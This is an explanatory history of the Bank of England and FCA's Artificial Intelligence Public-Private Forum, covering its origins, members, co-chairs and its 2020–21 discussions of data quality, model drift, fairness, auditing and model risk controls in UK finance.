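# The Bank of England and FCA's Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum, 2020–21

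## Why the Bank and the FCA set up the forum, 2019 to early 2020

The Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum (AIPPF) was a one-year advisory group on the safe use of artificial intelligence (AI) in UK finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced it in June 2019, published its terms of reference in January 2020 and launched it on 12 October 2020. Its 21 members came from financial firms, technology companies and universities. They met four times, and a final report followed in February 2022. The forum could not make rules. Its members gave personal views, which were not the policy of either regulator or of the members' employers.

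The Bank is the UK's central bank, responsible for monetary and financial stability. Its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, meaning roughly whether they can absorb losses and keep running. The FCA, a separate body, regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Banks and insurers answer to both, while many brokers, lenders and fund managers answer only to the FCA. If a bank uses a model to decide who gets a mortgage, the PRA is concerned with whether the model underestimates defaults, and the FCA with whether it turns people down unfairly. A third body, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), regulates data protection and would handle a
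case in which the bank had no right to use the applicants' data.

### Machine learning in UK finance in 2019

In 2019, the regulators mostly used "AI" to mean machine learning, in which programs fit a model to data or find patterns in it, rather than following rules written by a person as older programs did. Banks used it to search millions of documents when checking new customers against blacklists, and then to flag suspicious payments for human analysts. Insurers used it to estimate the likely cost of claims and price policies accordingly. Trading firms used it to decide where and when to place orders and how large to make them, and chatbots handled customers' routine questions.

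These examples come from a joint survey that the Bank and the FCA ran in the first half of 2019. The Bank published the headline results on 16 October on the survey's web page, *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019). Almost 300 firms received the questionnaire, 106 replied, and two thirds of those already used machine learning in some form. The median firm used it in two business areas. The most common uses were fraud detection, anti-money laundering, customer service and marketing.

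The two-thirds figure covers only the firms that answered, and is probably higher than the share across UK finance. According to the full report, also titled *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019), the Bank wrote to 58 firms and heard from 47 (81%), while the FCA wrote to 229 and heard from 63 (28%). Those replies add up to 110, not 106, possibly because four firms under the Bank or the PRA sent incomplete answers, as they had no machine learning at all. The Bank tried to cover every type of firm that it or the PRA regulates, and included several small ones that it thought were advanced. The FCA picked some of the largest and some of the fastest-growing firms in each sector, and the combined sample leaned somewhat towards larger firms. The regulators also suspected that some firms did not reply because they had nothing to report, and warned against treating the results as representative.

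Christopher Woolard, then the FCA's executive director of strategy and competition, had used the same survey three months earlier to describe AI use as less advanced. In *The future of regulation*, a speech of 16 July, Woolard (2019) called AI use among the firms the FCA regulates "nascent", with most of it in the back office and customer-facing uses still largely exploratory. In October the regulators reported that 56% of the applications firms had described were live, and that customer engagement was among the most mature areas. Both accounts can be true, since many firms had only one or two uses.

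On regulation, firms mostly wanted help with the existing rules. Some were unsure how these applied to machine learning and asked for guidance. Three quarters of respondents did not consider PRA and FCA rules an "unjustified" barrier to machine learning, and old IT systems and a shortage of data held firms back more. The summary on the web page leaves out "unjustified", which overstates the finding. In the full report, the regulators noted that good regulation is a barrier to some practices by design.

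Firms that did find the rules a constraint complained most often about model risk management. Model risk is the risk of harm or loss from a model that is wrong or used for the wrong purpose. Firms manage it by documenting their models, testing them before and after launch, and correcting them when they go wrong. Of the firms using machine learning, 57% governed the new models through their existing risk framework, and several expected that framework to need changes.

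One reason was explainability, which is how far a firm can explain a model's outputs to the people who build, check or regulate the model, or are affected by it. Woolard asked who the explanation is for when a lender refuses someone a mortgage. An expert, the chief executive and the customer would each need a different one. A firm can choose a simpler model that is easier to explain, but it may predict less well. In the survey, firms used explainability techniques in fewer than half of the cases they described, and checked results against a benchmark far more often.

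### The proposal and the Bank's reply

The plan for a forum came before the survey results were public. In 2018 Mark Carney, then Governor of the Bank, commissioned Huw van Steenis to review how UK finance might change over the next ten years and how the Bank should prepare. In *The future of finance report*, van Steenis (2019) described nine months of meetings with more than 300 people, including entrepreneurs, investors and consumer groups. The review came out on 20 June 2019 and covered AI among many other topics, including payments, cloud computing and climate risk.

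The proposal is recommendation 3.1 of the full review, the Bank of England's *Future of Finance*. Van Steenis wanted the Bank to set up a public-private working group with the FCA. The group would monitor how widespread machine learning might affect individual firms and the financial system, develop principles for responsible use and share best practice. It would also look at how the technology met current rules and "where old rules need updating", and pass its findings to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government had recently set up.

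Van Steenis singled out one of the existing rules, the Senior Managers Regime. Now part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), it makes named senior managers personally accountable for particular areas of a financial firm. This matters for AI because a person still has to answer for a decision made by a model. Van Steenis thought AI should meet the same standards of accountability as any other activity in finance, perhaps with some extra guidance.

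In November 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore had worked with industry on principles covering fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, which van Steenis thought the UK could adapt. Woolard was less keen on general principles. In July Woolard argued that they gave a useful framework, but that the risks of AI in trading had little in common with those in credit scoring or insurance, so the FCA would have to identify the harm and the safeguard case by case. Woolard also considered the current rules sufficient "for now".

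The Bank of England responded to van Steenis on the day the review came out, in a table that listed each recommendation beside the Bank's current work and planned action. In response to recommendation 3.1, it agreed to the working group but gave it the softer task of keeping regulators and firms talking about AI and exploring "whether principles and guidance could support safe adoption". Van Steenis had assumed principles were needed, but the Bank left that open and did not mention updating old rules in its commitment.

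That evening, in the Governor's annual Mansion House speech, *Enable, Empower, Ensure*, Carney (2019) went further than the written response. He said the Bank and the FCA would establish a forum to discuss the survey results "and determine an appropriate supervisory approach". This could mean that the forum would determine the approach, which would have given it a role in making policy, or that the regulators would set up the forum and then determine the approach themselves. The October survey report fits the second reading better, because in it the regulators kept the exploration of "potential policy areas" for themselves and described the group as a way to help the discussion.

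The Bank and the FCA's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum final report* (2022) dates the announcement to July 2019, with a footnote to Carney's speech, but the speech and the Bank's response are both from 20 June. Dave Ramsden, the deputy governor who co-chaired the forum for the Bank, correctly dated the plans to June 2019 in his *Opening remarks at the launch of the Artificial Intelligence Public Private Forum* (2020), as did the law firm A&O Shearman in its note *UK Regulators Take Steps to Establish Financial Services AI Public Private Forum* (2020).

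Earlier in 2019 the Bank's PRA and the FCA had set up a similar group, the Climate Financial Risk Forum, which worked with firms from across the financial system on best practice for climate risk. Carney mentioned it in the same speech, but did not present it as the template for the AI group.

### The terms of reference

The FCA published the terms of reference on 23 January 2020, according to Radmore, in *Financial Services AI public-private forum*. The document, the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum*, gave the forum three aims:

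- to share information about the practical challenges of using AI in finance, the barriers to it and its potential risks;
- to gather views on where principles, guidance or examples of good practice could help firms adopt it safely;
- to consider whether regulators would benefit from continuing industry input afterwards, and in what form, such as an industry code of conduct.

Discussion had to stay within three subjects: data, model risk management and validation, and governance. Van Steenis had named nearly the same three in the review as areas where better practice would make AI more resilient and fair. Their order also follows how problems spread, since biased data can spoil a model and a firm with weak governance may not notice.

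The terms excluded data privacy because, according to a footnote, data protection law was the responsibility of the ICO, not of the Bank or the FCA. This is hard to fault legally, and the terms allowed the ICO to attend as an observer, though observers had no part in setting the agenda. But it excluded much of what van Steenis had worried about, including how customers give and withdraw consent to the use of their data. Privacy was also difficult to keep out of a forum that had data as one of its three subjects, and the final report did include it.

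The forum would run for twelve months, after which its co-chairs would decide whether to continue it. It would meet at least four times, with a summary published after each meeting. It was to finish by publishing a document on the challenges firms faced, examples of good practice, areas where principles or guidance might help, and any areas where firms needed more clarity about how the regulatory framework applied to AI. Ramsden and Woolard were to co-chair it, but Sheldon Mills had replaced Woolard as the FCA's co-chair by the first meeting.

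The forum was formally independent of the Bank and the FCA. It carried out no responsibilities on their behalf and did not speak for them, and they did not have to endorse what it produced. But the two regulators had considerable control over how it ran. They chose the members and supplied both the co-chairs and the secretariat. Members could suggest topics and comment on draft minutes, but the co-chairs had the final say over agendas and meeting summaries. Non-public information and opinions from the workshops stayed confidential unless a majority of members agreed to release them, and the co-chairs decided when there was no clear majority.

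The Bank of England stated twice in the terms of reference that the forum's activities, discussions and outputs should not be taken as an indication of future policy. Policy would continue to go through each regulator's usual governance and public consultation. This was defensible, because a group of invited members, many of them from firms that the Bank or the FCA supervised, would have been a poor place to settle the rules for everyone else. But it also meant that the forum could fulfil its terms of reference without changing anything.

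The job narrowed between June 2019 and January 2020. The forum would gather views on where principles might be useful, not write them as van Steenis's group would have. Instead of looking for old rules that needed updating, it would look for places where the existing framework was unclear, which is close to what firms had asked for in the survey. Its aims no longer included van Steenis's explicit task of monitoring the effects on the wider financial system. Whatever Carney had meant about a supervisory approach, the forum would not determine one.

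The forum kept the partnership with the FCA, the focus on safe adoption and the promise to bring firms into the discussion. The possibility of new rules also remained, though not in every document. The terms of reference listed principles, guidance and industry good practice as things that might support safe adoption. The FCA's web page *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* added "regulation" to that list, and Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial services AI public private forum* (2020) also included it on the day of the January announcement. At the launch in October, Ramsden described the second aim as gathering views on where "principles, guidance, or regulation" could help, then repeated that the outputs were no guide to future policy.

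## The members, the co-chairs and the first meeting, October 2020

### Selecting the members

The Bank and the FCA chose the forum's members through a public call for applications, included in the terms of reference in January 2020. Applicants had one page to describe their work with AI and how their organisation used it. They also had to explain, in half a page, a problem their organisation had faced with AI, and suggest a topic for a workshop. How long the call stayed open is uncertain. The Bank of England's copy of the terms gives the dates as 6 January to 7 February, but they are still in square brackets, as in a draft, and the first is earlier than the announcement on 23 January.

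The criteria favoured practitioners. Members needed first-hand professional experience of AI and some technical understanding of it, and their organisation had to be using or developing it "at scale or in a significant way". Academics could qualify through their research. An understanding of how regulators think was preferable but not essential. *The FCA and Bank of England step into the AI and machine learning debate* (2020), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, stated that firms would have priority over public authorities and academics. The terms contain no such ranking, although a test based on scale was likely to favour firms.

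More than 100 people applied. According to the Bank of England's final report, the regulators had planned for about 15 members but picked 21 after consulting an independent senior adviser to the PRA. The table groups them by employer at the first meeting, using the attendance list in the Bank's minutes.

| Type of employer | Number | Members at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 6 | Sarah Gadd (Credit Suisse), Dan Kellett (Capital One UK), Shameek Kundu (Standard Chartered), Harriet Rees (Starling Bank), Jas Sandhu (Royal Bank of Canada), Amy Shi-Nash (HSBC) |
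| Cloud and large technology companies | 5 | Jason Barto and Hugh Christensen (Amazon Web Services), Kate Rosenshine (Microsoft UK), Phil Tetlow (IBM UK), James Tromans (Google Cloud) |
| Data and AI software firms | 3 | Fiona Browne (Datactics), Javier Campos-Zabala (Experian), Rachel Kirkham (MindBridge AI) |
| Card networks | 2 | Michael Dewar (Mastercard), Jessica Lennard (Visa) |
| Insurers and pensions | 2 | Owen Morris (Aviva), Gwilym Morrison (Royal London) |
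| Asset managers | 1 | Andy Moniz (Putnam Investments) |
| Research | 2 | Cosmina Dorobantu (Alan Turing Institute), Philip Treleaven (University College London) |

Eight of the 21 members worked for companies that sell technology or data, often to banks and insurers. Amazon Web Services was the only employer with two seats. Registered charities and non-governmental organisations were eligible under the terms, but no consumer group appears on the list.

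All 21 served as individuals. The terms required them to further the interests of the market as a whole, not those of their employer, and a member who stepped down could not automatically pass the seat to a colleague. In practice, members kept their seats when they changed jobs. The Bank of England's attendance list for the second meeting, in February 2021, shows that Kundu had left Standard Chartered for Truera, an AI software company. That left five members from banks and four from data and software firms. The Bank's June list shows that Moniz had moved to Acadian Asset Management and Shi-Nash to National Australia Bank.

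Tromans filled the Google seat at the first meeting, and Michael Baldwin, also of Google Cloud, filled it at the second and third. Google had no automatic right to name a successor, so the regulators would have had to invite Baldwin. He later left Google too, and appears as "ex-Google" on the Bank of England's final membership list. Attendance stayed high but fell by one at each meeting, from 21 members at the first to 18 at the fourth, according to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* (2021) for 1 October.

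Four observer bodies attended the first meeting: the ICO, the Treasury, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and the FICC Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that writes voluntary standards for wholesale bond, currency and commodity markets. The government's Office for Artificial Intelligence joined them at the second. The forum's terms gave an "FMSB-type structure" as one form that continuing industry input could take after the forum.

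### The co-chairs and moderators

Ramsden co-chaired all four meetings for the Bank. The terms of reference named Woolard as the FCA's co-chair, but he never chaired a meeting. Regulation Tomorrow's *Christopher Woolard appointed interim chief executive of FCA* (2020) reports that on 24 January 2020, the day after the forum was announced, the FCA announced that the Treasury had made Woolard the FCA's interim chief executive. The FCA explained that Andrew Bailey was leaving the post to become Governor of the Bank.

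Sheldon Mills, until then the FCA's director of competition, took over Woolard's old post on an interim basis on 16 March 2020, according to the FCA. Mills co-chaired the forum's first three meetings. He became the FCA's executive director for consumers and competition in December 2020, between the first and second meetings.

The last co-chair, Jessica Rusu, joined the FCA from Chetwood Financial, a digital bank, where she was chief data officer. She had earlier run analytics for eBay in Europe. The FCA hired her as its first chief data, information and intelligence officer, starting in June 2021. According to Central Banking's *UK's FCA appoints five women to senior roles*, it announced the appointment on 25 February, the day before the forum's second meeting. At the third meeting, on 15 June, Mills told members that Rusu would replace him from the next quarter.

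Rusu therefore co-chaired only the fourth meeting, on 1 October 2021. She and Ramsden signed the foreword to the final report. The final membership list names her as the FCA's co-chair without mentioning Mills, so anyone relying on it alone would think she had co-chaired the forum all year.

Victoria Saporta of the Bank moderated the first and third meetings, Nick Cook of the FCA the second, and Varun Paul of the Bank the fourth. Saporta also chaired the workshops. Paul was part of the secretariat, which had five people from the Bank and two from the FCA.

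### Meetings and workshops

Covid-19 delayed the first meeting until October 2020, according to *BoE and FCA Plan Report on Impact of AI in Financial Services*, a report in the trade publication A-Team Insight. Under the forum's terms, members were expected to attend in person, but the forum did all of its work online.

The forum met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The published minutes name everyone present but attribute opinions to "members", "several members" or "one member". This probably made it easier for people to discuss their own firms' weaknesses in front of a regulator. However, readers cannot tell whether a view about, say, responsibility for bought-in models came from a bank or from a company that sells them.

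Competition law set another limit, because some members worked for direct rivals. Under the terms, they could not disclose commercially sensitive information such as prices, customer details or company strategy. If one did, other firms with employees at the meeting could also face prosecution, even if those employees had said nothing.

At the first meeting, the co-chairs and members agreed a plan for 2021: data in the first quarter, model risk management in the second and governance in the third, with a workshop two weeks after each meeting. The later minutes refer to several workshops on each subject. The governance workshops were due in the last quarter of 2021, after the forum's twelve months had ended.

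Little is public about what people said in the workshops. At the launch, Ramsden promised "summary reports of all Forum and workshop discussions". This went beyond the forum's terms, which provided only for summaries of meetings. The FCA's page on the forum links to the minutes of the four meetings and to the final report, but to no workshop summary, so the regulators probably never published any. The final report draws on the workshops but combines them with the meetings in each chapter, so readers cannot tell which points came from the workshops. The Bank of England stated in the terms of the forum's successor, the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, that it and the FCA "do not expect to publish the outputs of the workshops".

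### Ramsden's launch speech

In his speech on 12 October, Ramsden arranged the risks of AI in four levels, each building on the one before. The first is the data, which may contain biases. The second is the models trained on those data, which have to keep working when conditions change and produce outputs that somebody can explain. The third is the firm, which needs controls and clear accountability. The fourth is the financial system, where AI could amplify unexpected market moves.

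Data, models and firms matched the three subjects in the terms of reference, and each had its own meeting. The financial system had no separate meeting, even though its stability is one of the Bank's main responsibilities. Members could still raise it under other headings.

Ramsden also described the regulation of AI as "somewhat fragmented", with different rules covering data, models and governance. He wanted policy to balance broad principles with detailed rules, and to stay useful as the technology changed.

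Ramsden cited a recent survey of banks and insurers to show how the pandemic had affected demand. About 45% of the firms said that Covid-19 had made AI and data science more important to their future operations, about 55% reported no change, and none reported a fall. The survey, conducted in August 2020, drew only 32 responses: 17 from UK banks, nine from foreign banks operating in the UK and six from insurers, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models used by UK banks?* (2021). The Bank later left the insurers out of its published results because six were too few to represent the sector. Half of the banks reported an increase in importance, so if every firm answered the question, only one or two insurers reported one.

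The growing importance of machine learning and data science did not always bring more funding. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking*, found that about a third of banks had more of these applications under way. Only 16% had increased funding or staff for existing applications, and a similar share had cut them. For planned applications, 23% reported an increase in resources and 11.5% a decrease. Still, the downturn had not reduced investment on the whole, although the three Bank staff had expected it to, as downturns usually do.

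### The first meeting's questions

Members had received six questions before the meeting:

1. What are the main short-term and long-term trends in AI, given the effects of Covid-19?
2. What can finance learn from other sectors?
3. What stops firms from adopting AI, especially smaller ones?
4. Do firms need a separate framework for managing AI risk?
5. How should they adapt their existing governance?
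6. What do members most want from policymakers?

Much of the discussion was about data. Members pointed out that navigation apps and online shops often use fairly simple algorithms and succeed because they have large amounts of good data. Fair access to data might therefore do more for competition in finance than better models. Poor access was also one of the biggest barriers to adopting AI, along with uncertainty about the data's origins and biases.

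Skills were another barrier. Boards lacked knowledge of data science, and firms struggled to find one person with all the necessary skills. Large firms could hire a team instead, while small ones might use automated machine learning, in which software does much of the work of building a model. Members warned that this makes the process harder to document. As a result, the firms with the fewest specialists could end up understanding their models the least. Members suggested that beginners start with a small project for which they already have the data and the support of the business.

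They thought financial firms could learn from technology companies to check at the outset that data represent the people a product is meant for. They also recommended testing models with inputs designed to make them fail, and using teams drawn from several parts of the firm, since a narrow team testing for a single result may miss an unintended one.

### Covid-19 and drift

Several members thought that the pandemic had sped up the adoption of AI and that firms needed to make sure their controls kept pace. The pandemic had also made some existing models less reliable, because of drift.

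Drift occurs when conditions change after a firm has trained a model. In data drift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes. A lender may have trained its model on applicants with steady jobs and then receive many applications from people on furlough. In concept drift, the probability of each outcome given the inputs, P(Y | X), changes. Before the pandemic, a borrower with no recent arrears was usually a fairly safe risk. Once lenders were offering payment holidays, someone with no arrears might have no income, so the same record could mean a higher chance of default. Both kinds of drift can happen at once.

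The forum's definitions vary. The October minutes define concept drift as a change in the "statistical properties of the data", which could cover either kind. The final report defines data drift as an unanticipated change in inputs, concept drift as a change in the statistical properties of the output, and model drift as a loss of performance when the relationship between inputs and output changes.

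There was some evidence that drift was a real problem in 2020. In the August survey, about 35% of banks reported that Covid-19 had harmed the performance of their machine learning models. Bholat and his co-authors thought the likely cause was large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which required banks to recalibrate their models. But the survey did not measure how much performance had fallen or how important the affected models were to the banks.

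In the minutes, members presented drift as a particular difficulty for AI because AI models learn continuously from live data. Drift and continuous learning are separate problems. A fixed model is more exposed to drift because it cannot adjust, while one that keeps learning may adjust but may also come to behave differently from the version the firm tested. Members acknowledged in the final report that most AI applications in finance were of the fixed kind. Their remedy, more continuous monitoring and validation in place of one-off tests, makes sense for both kinds of model.

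### An AI framework or practical guidance

Members disagreed on whether firms needed a separate framework for AI risk. Some of the points they raised favour one. Besides drift, AI could bring less familiar risks involving privacy, cyber security and transfer learning (reusing what a model learned on one task for another). Firms were also combining previously separate data sets, and automated decisions could spread an error quickly.

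On the other side, many of these risks also apply to traditional models, and firms already had structures for dealing with them. Bholat and his co-authors noted that traditional models had needed recalibrating during the pandemic too. An AI model also has to fit with a firm's existing arrangements for data, model risk and operational resilience, which a separate framework might duplicate. Members broadly agreed that controls should be proportionate to the model's complexity and use. The minutes do not show how many people took each side, and the Bank's short account of the meeting, in the December article by Bholat and his co-authors, leaves out the disagreement.

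Members agreed more about what they wanted from policymakers. They saw value in the AI principles that regulators and governments had published around the world, but firms had trouble applying them to everyday decisions. Most sets of principles cover data protection, for instance, but give much less guidance on what a regulator expects a firm to do about it. One member asked for real examples of failures, with an explanation of what could have prevented them.

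Members also complained that terms such as "fairness" and "transparency" had no standard definition or measure. This is a practical problem for model builders. A fair lending model could approve the same share of applicants from each group, or make mistakes equally often for each group, and it may be impossible to do both. Members also wanted clear roles for everyone from model designers to the board, and thought firms should consider the effects on customers as part of their governance.

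Finally, members wanted regulators to avoid conflicting requirements between countries, sectors and within the UK. None of these requests was for less regulation. Practical guidance can be more demanding than a general principle because it gives supervisors something specific to check.

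## The meetings on data and model risk, February and June 2021

The forum's second meeting, on 26 February 2021, was about data. Members discussed it under four headings: quality, strategy and economics, governance and ethics, and standards and regulation. The third meeting, on 15 June, was about the models that firms build from those data. The Bank of England's final report covers many of the same points in more detail.

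### Data quality

Members thought many data problems arose because firms were applying their old controls to AI. A traditional credit model might have 20 inputs, few enough for an analyst to check each one. A machine learning model might have thousands, many of which developers build from raw data, such as a customer's average balance in the week before payday. Two teams may build slightly different versions of the same input, or "feature", which can cause confusion and errors. According to the Bank of England's February minutes, existing controls may be inadequate for this volume and variety, or for the number of uses a firm finds for one model.

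Firms are used to checking that data are accurate and up to date, but with AI it matters more that the data are complete and represent the right people. A lender's records can all be correct and still produce a misleading model if they include hardly any self-employed borrowers. In the Bank of England's final report, members noted that BCBS 239, an international standard for risk data at the largest banks, covers accuracy, completeness and timeliness but not representativeness. They suggested adding representativeness, along with "data cards" that briefly describe each dataset, and piloting the idea in consumer credit.

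Members cited a 2020 survey which found that data scientists spent 45% of their time preparing data. They also thought that labelling data consistently could improve predictions more than fine-tuning the model. They said data quality was often poor because of a mixture of missing knowledge, too few skilled staff and a lack of ownership by senior people.

### Alternative and synthetic data

Alternative data come from outside a firm's usual records, such as satellite images, scraped web pages and telematics (for example, a car's record of how someone drives). Firms often buy them from vendors and may not know how the vendors got them. A vendor that scrapes websites may have no right to sell the results, and someone who accepted a website's cookies probably did not expect a lender to use the information collected. If the vendor supplies only totals or averages, the buyer cannot check the individual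 records for errors and biases.

Another legal problem is inside information, which is non-public, price-sensitive information that investors may not trade on. An investor could, for example, count the cars outside a retailer's shops in satellite images and estimate its sales before it reports them. Members raised the issue in February. In June they asked whether such data might count as inside information if the vendor sold them to only a few firms, but they did not reach an answer.

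Synthetic data come from an algorithm that imitates real data. Firms use them to share data without exposing customers, or to build models when they have too few real records. The relationships between variables are hard to reproduce. A synthetic dataset could have the right average income and average debt but lose the link between the two, which is what a lender most needs to know. Members therefore wanted firms to use real data to test any model trained on synthetic data. As a result, synthetic data can speed up building a model much more than approving it.

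### Data strategy and economics

Members found it hard to put a value on data, particularly when a few suppliers dominate a market or restrict access. Established firms have years of customer records, while new firms often have better technology but little data. Equal access to third-party data would help the newer firms compete.

However, it could also make the data worse. If a firm pays to collect, clean and document a dataset and competitors can use it on the same terms, the firm gets less of the benefit and has less reason to keep the quality high. Members made this point about open data sharing, in which customers can have one firm pass their data to another. They also worried that equal access would make it harder for the market to reward good suppliers and drop bad ones, and that passing data between more parties would create more opportunities to mishandle them.

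How serious this problem is depends on the price. If everyone can buy a dataset but good data cost more, the supplier still gains from quality. The incentive is weakest when access is free or the price is the same regardless of quality. Members wanted prices to reflect the value that data generate, but did not work out how to measure it. The Bank of England's final report included a more practical idea, modelled on food labelling. Vendors would have to disclose how old the data are, how representative they are and when they last sought permission to use them. Buyers could then tell good data from bad without a regulator setting prices.

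### Privacy, fairness and bias

The Bank of England's terms of reference had excluded data privacy, but members discussed it at the February meeting, which the ICO's deputy commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, helped open. They listed privacy among their main challenges and were concerned that combining datasets could create risks that nobody had considered when approving each one separately. They also discussed technical safeguards such as federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data, and asked for data protection and financial regulators to develop consistent standards together.

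Members also thought that people often confused fairness with bias. Bias is a systematic tilt in data or in a model's results, and fairness is a judgement about which tilts are acceptable. An insurer that charges riskier businesses more is biased on purpose, and few people object. A lending model that uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity is also biased, and most people would call it unfair. Deleting the ethnicity field does not solve this, because the model can still use the postcode. The firm may even need data on ethnicity to find out whether the model discriminates, which brings back the privacy problem.

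Members said firms were more comfortable discussing fair processes than fair outcomes. A lender can apply the same criteria to everyone, which is a fair process in one sense, and still reject one group far more often. AI may force firms to decide what outcome they want, because developers may have to define fairness mathematically in the model. Members thought this was often a business decision, although equality law limits the options. They also asked whether firms owe fair treatment to corporate customers or only to individuals, since the answer could affect how banks lend to small businesses.

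### Auditing and regulating AI

In February, members said there was no best practice for auditing AI. It was unclear whether an audit should cover the model, the data or both, whether it should test for accuracy, explainability or fairness, and who should write the audit framework. AI auditors had no equivalent of the accounting standards that financial auditors use to check a company's accounts.

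The ICO was already consulting on how audits of AI might work, though data protection is only part of what a bank would want to check. In the Bank of England's final report, members added that internal auditors often lacked the skills to audit AI, so firms might need outside specialists. A vendor might also have to reveal trade secrets to get its product certified.

Members thought regulators could either require firms to explain how a model works, or treat the model as a black box and regulate its inputs, outputs and effects on customers. They thought the choice should depend on how the firm uses the model and how much is at stake. Clear rules on explainability might give firms the confidence to use AI, but could also prevent useful innovation.

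### Guidance written for static models

At the June meeting, Ramsden argued that much of the existing guidance on model risk management suited models that do not change. His example was the guidance for stress tests, in which banks estimate how they would cope with a severe recession. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for stress testing* (2018), a bank should list its models and document each one well enough for an outside expert to replicate its results. People who did not build the model should then validate it, and the bank should repeat the checks periodically. These checks can become outdated if a model keeps learning, so Ramsden suggested that future frameworks might focus on how models behave after launch.

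This criticism is fair, but the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles are more flexible than it implies. They already call for monitoring after launch, at a frequency that takes account of the model's complexity. It is harder to decide when a model has changed enough to need approval again. The principles count any variation that requires separate validation as a separate model, but an AI model can change in hundreds of small steps. Members said in the final report that firms sometimes set a high threshold for a "material" change because repeating the whole approval process takes so much time.

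The principles also applied only to stress-test models, and not to insurers. The PRA published broader principles in 2023. According to Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, the PRA extended these to stress-test models at some large banks in April 2026.

### Old risks at a larger scale

Members agreed that most of the risks of AI models were not new, but firms were now using the models on a larger scale, and the models had become more complex and opaque. Members noted in the final report that a faulty model can give thousands of customers the same bad advice in a short time, more than a human adviser who misunderstands a product could mislead.

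Members disagreed about how much power AI gives firms over customers. One suggested that life insurers could come to know practically everything about a person, which might undermine the pooling of risk that insurance depends on. If insurers could predict exactly who would fall ill, those people might have to pay for nearly all of their own risk. Another member replied that the models gave a more concise picture of customers' behaviour, but not a complete one.

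Complexity also affects the "three lines of defence" that financial firms use to control risk. The first line is the business teams that build and use the models, the second is independent risk and compliance teams, and the third is internal audit. Members thought AI had weakened the second and third lines, because the people in them often could not fully understand what they were checking. According to the Bank of England's June minutes, developers sometimes simplify a model's code before handing it to the second line. The reviewers may then be checking something different from the model that customers deal with.

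Members suggested that the first line could monitor each model while the second keeps an overview of all of them. In the Bank of England's final report, they also recommended training and closer contact between the two lines, but warned that this could make the second line less independent.

### Controls on AI models

Members discussed controls for different points in a model's life. A firm would first sort its models into tiers by risk and spend more effort on the riskier ones. A model's complexity is a poor guide to its risk, since firms often used complex models for low-risk tasks and simpler ones where they had to explain decisions. One member expected firms to use more complex models for high-risk tasks as they became more confident.

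Before approving a complex model, the second line would ask whether a simpler one would do. Several members wanted firms to build a simpler "challenger" model and compare the two. In the final report, members estimated that AI credit-card models had up to 10% more predictive power than logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. That gain could be worth a lot to a large lender, but a small lender might prefer the simpler model because it can explain it.

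One member recommended launching new models gradually, on 1% of traffic, then 5%, and so on. This limits how many customers a bad model can affect. It works well for detecting faults that appear quickly, such as a sudden jump in refusals, but is less useful for bad lending decisions, which may take months to result in missed payments.

Internal audit had traditionally monitored models at intervals after launch, but members thought some AI models needed real-time monitoring by the first or second line of defence. Several preferred to monitor outputs because there were too many inputs to assess. They acknowledged that outputs were also becoming harder to assess as models moved from yes-or-no answers to descriptions.

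Firms also need logs so they can reproduce a decision if a customer asks about it. Members were unsure which data, code and test results a firm should keep, and whether to keep them for weeks or years. Storage costs money, and data protection law restricts how long firms can hold personal data.

The last control is failover, which means switching to a backup when the main model fails. One member thought every model, however simple, should have a failover procedure. In the Bank of England's final report, members wanted firms to agree before launch on what could go wrong, who would be responsible and how to respond. They also noted that firms did not hold the retraining process to the same resilience standards as their other systems, and that this had already caused problems for some.

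All of this is harder with a model from an outside supplier. Suppliers rarely accept liability for how clients use their models, so contracts usually leave responsibility with the client, who may know much less than the supplier about how the model works.

### An illustrative example: switch or repair

Several members thought firms were paying too little attention to what happens when an important model starts to fail. A firm can switch to another model and risk disruption, or repair the live one while it continues to produce bad decisions.

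In this invented example, a lender makes 6,000 loans a month using an AI model, and each default costs it £3,000. Normally 3% of borrowers default. Then borrowers' behaviour changes, as it did during the pandemic, and the rate rises to 5%, or 300 defaults a month. The lender has a simpler backup model that normally does slightly worse. But the backup relies on fewer of the patterns that no longer hold, so its default rate would now be 4%, or 240 defaults a month. Switching to it would cost £200,000 for testing, connecting systems and having staff process some applications by hand.

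| Choice | Cost if the repair takes one month | Cost if the repair takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the AI model running during the repair | £900,000 | £2.7 million |
| Switch to the simpler model during the repair | £920,000 | £2.36 million |

The switch saves £180,000 a month in defaults, so it pays for itself after about five weeks. Retraining can involve a long approval process, which favours switching. For this reason, members recommended having a simple backup or "shadow" model ready, which would also reduce the cost of the switch.

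The table leaves out some important harms and risks. Keeping the AI model for three months means 180 more people take on loans they cannot repay. Switching could interrupt lending, and the simpler model may turn down some good customers whom the AI model would have accepted. The backup may also have learned from the same outdated data. If its default rate had risen to 5% too, the lender would have spent £200,000 without reducing defaults.

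The lender would not know these default rates when it had to choose. It would have to rely on early signs such as missed first payments, and even those can be misleading. Members pointed out, for example, that credit bureau data had not shown pandemic payment holidays.

### Systemic risks

Some risks arise only when many models operate at once. One is herding, in which trading firms that use similar data and models may all sell at the same time and cause a crash. Another is tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without agreeing to. Pricing models could learn to do this if any price cut only leads the other models to cut their prices too.

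Models can also interact in unplanned ways, especially when one uses another's output. For example, a fraud model that flags too many payments could cause a credit model that relies on those flags to refuse honest customers. Firms usually train and test their models separately, so they may not notice the problem until both are in use.

One member divided these risks into intentional ones, where people exploit the technology for profit, and unintentional ones, which come from models interacting. Members debated whether regulators should respond more strictly to the first kind. This would be difficult with tacit collusion, for example, because a firm could profit from high prices that its model had learned to set without being instructed to.

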